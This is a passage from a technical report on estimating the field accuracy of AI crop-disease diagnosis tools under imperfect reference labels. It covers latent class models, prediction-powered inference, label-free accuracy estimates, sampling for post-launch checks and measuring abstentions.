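Shared mistakes do more damage because the corrected accuracy can still look reasonable. A tool that copied the experts completely would get a corrected accuracy of 131%, which is obviously wrong. But suppose a tool is right on only 72% of photos and makes the same mistake as the experts on 11%, about twice the share expected by chance. It also agrees with the experts on 75% of photos, so the formula again gives 90%. Developers should therefore not correct a score with the error rates of experts who also labelled the training photos, unless a laboratory has checked for shared mistakes.

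Reference labels made by AI models raise the same problem. Ganesh and colleagues took their labels from a vote of five models. DaViT-Base, a network they trained on the panel's labels, matched the panel's diagnosis on 73% of photos, against 43% for Plantix. Part of that gap arises because Plantix gave no diagnosis for 36% of the photos, and these counted as wrong. On the rest, it matched the panel about 67% of the time. The remaining difference may reflect better diagnosis by DaViT-Base or tendencies it learned from the panel's labels. The team left out photos whose reference label was Plantix's own answer, but scored GPT-5.4 against labels it had voted on. An expert check of a few hundred randomly chosen photos from the study would show how much the panel's tendencies affect the scores.

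### Estimating the tool's and the experts' errors together

When nobody has measured the experts' errors, a latent class model can estimate them along with the tool's. "Latent" refers to the plant's true state, which nobody observes directly. *Evaluation of Neutrophil Gelatinase-Associated Lipocalin and Cystatin C in Early Diagnosis*, a kidney disease study, sets out the equations for two tests. Let π be the share of infected plants, a1 and b1 the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and a2 and b2 the experts':

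```
both say infected      = π × a1 × a2             + (1 − π) × (1 − b1) × (1 − b2)
only the tool does     = π × a1 × (1 − a2)       + (1 − π) × (1 − b1) × b2
only the experts do    = π × (1 − a1) × a2       + (1 − π) × b1 × (1 − b2)
neither does           = π × (1 − a1) × (1 − a2) + (1 − π) × b1 × b2
```

The four shares must add up to 1, so one survey supplies three independent numbers for five unknowns, and many answers fit. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that surveying a second population with a different share of infected plants solves the problem. The second population adds three numbers and only one unknown, making six of each. For example, the tool and the experts could each judge the same 1,000 plants in two districts.

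| Who says "infected" | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 78 |
| Only the tool | 130 | 92 |
| Only the experts | 154 | 146 |
| Neither | 326 | 684 |

These counts, which required no laboratory tests, fit a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, experts with 80% sensitivity and 84% specificity, and infection rates of 60% and 10%. The only other solution swaps infected and healthy plants.

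Researchers who cannot find two suitable populations can use three tests in one population, which gives seven numbers to estimate seven unknowns. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* did this at health facilities in Nairobi. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Cost-Effectiveness of Alternative Methods for Detection of Soil-Transmitted Helminths* treated each school or community in western Kenya as a population with its own infection rate. Villages could be treated the same way for crops. Medical researchers often fit these models with Bayesian methods, which can include outside knowledge of the tests. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* cites a study that fitted Hui and Walter's model this way.

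The Nairobi study lists three assumptions: the populations differ in how common the disease is, each test is equally accurate in all of them, and the tests' errors are independent once the true state is known. Developers can easily meet the first by choosing districts with and without an outbreak. The second is doubtful for a leaf classifier, since networks like Shibuya's lose much of their accuracy on new farms. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* notes that the performance of even laboratory tests varies with the population.

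Independence is also hard to defend when both the tool and the experts look at leaves. Suppose that a fifth of infected plants show no symptoms, and that the tool and the experts each flag 90% of plants with symptoms and 10% of plants without. Because their answers depend only on symptoms, the model will treat the plants with symptoms as the infected ones and estimate a sensitivity of 90% for each. Measured against PCR, each has a sensitivity of only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

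*Evaluation of the sensitivity and specificity of three diagnostic tests*, a study of a bacterial infection in cattle and buffaloes, recommends defining the hidden state by what the tests can detect. For cassava, that means stating whether "diseased" refers to visible symptoms or to the presence of the virus. Using PCR as a third test adds different evidence, but the tool and the experts would still miss the same symptomless plants. Because their errors are linked, the statistical model needs an extra term for that dependence and more data to estimate it.

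### Combining many expert labels with a few laboratory tests

Experts can check thousands of photos in the time it takes to collect and test a few hundred leaves. A developer can use both. Suppose that the tool agrees with experts on 78% of 2,000 farmer photos. For another 200 photos, chosen at random from the same log, collectors also take a leaf for PCR. On these 200, the tool matches the experts 77% of the time and PCR 72% of the time. The experts' labels therefore make the tool look five points better than it is, and the corrected estimate is:

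```
0.78 − (0.77 − 0.72) = 0.73
```

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for combining a machine-learning system's predictions with a few trusted measurements. Here, the experts' verdicts take the place of the predictions. Survey statisticians had long used the same calculation under the name "difference estimator". The 95% margin of error comes from giving each photo a score of 1 if the tool matches the reference and 0 if not:

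```
1.96 × √( variance of (expert score − PCR score) / 200  +  variance of expert score / 2,000 )
```

If the two scores differ on 30 of the 200 photos, and the tool is correct on 20 of them by the experts' labels and on the other 10 by PCR, the variance of the difference is 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475. The variance of the expert score is 0.78 × 0.22, or 0.1716. The margin is then 5.6 points. The expert labels alone would give 78% with a margin of 1.8 points, but that interval excludes the better estimate of 73%. PCR alone would give 72% with a margin of 6.2 points.

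The expert labels therefore helped only a little, and with less accurate experts they would not have helped at all. If the experts disagreed with PCR on 19% of plants, as they did on brown streak, the margin would be 6.3 points, worse than with PCR alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the expert labels an adjustable weight w, chosen from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), on evaluating models with few human labels, uses the same form:

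```
estimate = w × 0.78 + (0.72 − w × 0.77)
```

With w = 1, this estimate is the 73% above, and with w = 0 it uses the PCR results alone. The table shows the margins, in percentage points, for 200 PCR tests and 2,000 expert labels.

| Experts and PCR disagree on | PCR alone | Full correction (w = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% of plants | 6.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 15% of plants | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
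| 19% of plants | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

A developer can also use the formula to decide in advance how many tests to buy. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives such calculations for a fixed supply of cheap labels, and warns that counting those labels as confirmed leads to samples that are too small. A margin of error of 5 percentage points would take about 310 tests using PCR alone. With 2,000 expert labels and the full correction, it would take about 260 if the experts disagreed with PCR on 15% of plants, and about 120 if they disagreed on 7%.

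The guarantee of Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method assumes that both sets are random samples from the same population. If collectors take leaves only from farms near the road, the five-point correction may be wrong for farms farther away. The intervals are also calculated as if the photos were independent, so 200 leaves from ten farms would need the adjustment for clustering.

The easily obtained labels in this method don't have to come from people. FarmerChat's developers could use the panel's labels on thousands of photos and ask experts to diagnose a few hundred of them, chosen at random. The result would be only as accurate as the experts, but would no longer depend on how often the panel was right.

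### Estimates with no diagnoses at all

A new district may have thousands of photos and no confirmed diagnoses. The crudest estimate of accuracy is the tool's average confidence. For the ResNet-50 that Xiang and colleagues tested on PlantDoc, this estimate would have been 80%, when the actual accuracy was 32%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a better use of confidence. They set a cut-off so that the number of source photos with confidence above it equals the number the model got right. If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 source photos, and 900 of the 1,000 have a confidence above 62%, the cut-off is 62%. If 3,500 of 5,000 photos from the new district (70%) are above it, the estimated accuracy there is 70%.

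Garg and colleagues tested this method on everyday photos, satellite images, microscope images and text. Its estimates were typically off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. When the new data contained unfamiliar kinds of a known class, such as animals of a species missing from the training photos, the best version was off by 7 to 18 points. A crop variety or stage of infection that is new to the classifier is the same kind of change. The method is also harder to apply to a model trained on PlantVillage, because if the model is right on 99.73% of laboratory images, the cut-off depends on about three of every 1,000 photos.

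Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose two villages send identical photos of yellow leaves, but the cause is a lack of nitrogen in one and a virus in the other. The tool returns the same diagnoses with the same confidences for both, so any estimate that uses only the photos must also be the same, even though the tool could be right in one village and wrong in the other.

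Estimates are even worse for scores that depend on rare classes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjusted the classifier's confidence scores separately for each class. Across tests on everyday photos and skin lesions, this cut the average error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 points, and the error in estimated F1 from 21 to 14. When the new photos contained only the two rarest classes, estimated accuracy was still off by 22 points. An outbreak of a rare crop disease would also shift a photo collection toward rare classes.

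Developers can also estimate accuracy by comparing models with each other. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), when two networks differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their training photos, the share of test photos on which they agree is close to their accuracy, provided the test photos are similar to the training photos. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends this to new data by comparing several networks. For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 98% of source photos and 70% of target photos, and another pair agrees on 94% and 58%. These two points define a line relating source agreement to target agreement. The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line, so a network with 96% accuracy on source photos would have about 64% on target photos.

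Agreement between networks is a misleading guide to accuracy when the networks share a mistake. Xiang and colleagues' five related networks may have shared mistakes on unknown diseases. If every network has learned to associate a shade of paper or a sunny day with late blight, they will all agree on the wrong answer. The survey describes an experiment that regroups images by blueness to change the mix of common and rare features and break the link between agreement and accuracy.

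When deciding whether to launch, overestimating accuracy does more harm than underestimating it. *ODD* (2025) therefore aims for a lower limit on accuracy and counts how often the true figure falls below it. But such limits rest on assumptions about how field photographs differ from laboratory images, and nobody can check those assumptions without confirmed diagnoses. Label-free estimates are better used as a warning. If estimated accuracy falls sharply in one district, the developer can run the next PCR tests there. A guess at whether each of the classifier's diagnoses is right can also stand in for a confirmed label in prediction-powered inference, which uses a few confirmed cases to correct the bias in the guesses.

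### Checks after launch

No crop diagnosis service seems to have published a routine check of randomly chosen user photos. The best published example to follow comes from eye screening. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated software that looks for eye damage from diabetes and had screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu. About once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, the team drew around 400 images at random from all uses of the software, and three eye specialists graded each one. The published analysis covers 4,537 images, one per patient, from 45 sites in the Aravind hospital network.

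The software detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly classed 96.4% of the other patients as not severe. Crop services could copy most of this design, but they should avoid two of its weaknesses. The team counted only images on which all three specialists reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The sample also contained only 146 severe cases in over four years, or about eight a quarter. One missed case would lower a quarter's sensitivity by about 12 points, so no single quarter could reveal a moderate decline. A crop service that sampled extra photos in which the classifier had diagnosed a dangerous disease would at least get a usable precision figure every season.

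Seasonal checks need large samples because they compare two uncertain estimates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, a developer needs about 290 independent photos per season. With five photos per farm and a within-farm correlation of 0.2, that rises to about 520 photos from 105 farms per season. Software updates need a different check, in which both versions diagnose the same confirmed photos. Brant and colleagues caution that an update meant to improve a model can make it worse.

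Abstentions also need checking, because a tool can raise its score by declining every difficult photo. In the eye study, the software classed 947 images as unreadable, and the specialists classed 596. The software rejected at least 351 images that people could grade, although those patients were referred to a doctor. FarmerChat withheld 328,520 photos from diagnosis, and Ganesh and colleagues have not yet measured how many were usable. Experts could estimate the share by checking a random sample of 300. If they found 60 usable, the estimate would be 20%, give or take 4.5 points, or roughly 51,000 to 81,000 of the withheld photos.

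A visit or message a week or two after the diagnosis can supply evidence that the original photo lacked. For example, experts can make a firmer reference diagnosis from a second photo taken once young blight spots have developed. Recovery is weaker evidence, because some plants recover on their own and a spray that works against several diseases can succeed even after a wrong diagnosis.

The farmers who reply may also differ from those who do not. If 300 of 1,000 farmers reply and 80% of them report success, but only half of the other 700 succeeded, the success rate for all 1,000 is 59%. Calling a random 50 of the farmers who did not reply would show whether the two groups differ.

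Some crop programmes, such as Plantwise, already do part of this work. Plantwise runs clinics where "plant doctors" diagnose samples that farmers bring in. Its *Data validation and analysis* (2014) lists five questions for reviewing the clinics' records, including whether the diagnosis is specific, whether it is plausible and whether the doctor recorded the key symptoms. Such a review can cheaply find errors in an app's log, but it needs local knowledge. In FarmerChat's Kenyan photos, the most commonly named problem was a leaf spot of beet, although beet was not among the five most common crops. A reviewer might suspect an error without knowing that Swiss chard, which Kenyans widely grow and call spinach, is the same species as beet. The review also cannot catch a plausible mistake, such as early blight diagnosed as late blight in a wet week.

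According to the PlantwisePlus Blog, the organisations that ran Plantix's test in Tamil Nadu met with government officials after the app was already in use and revised its advice for 19 diseases. Such reviews are worth repeating, since a correct diagnosis with an outdated pesticide recommendation can still harm the farmer. However, this single review does not show whether the app's accuracy held up in later seasons.

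Digital Green plans to have reviewers correct its new system's answers under written guidelines, which lets them review far more photos than if they diagnosed each one from scratch. This works well for collecting training labels but poorly for measuring accuracy, because reviewers who see an answer first may accept a plausible mistake. For the random sample used to measure accuracy, reviewers should diagnose each photo before they see the system's answer.
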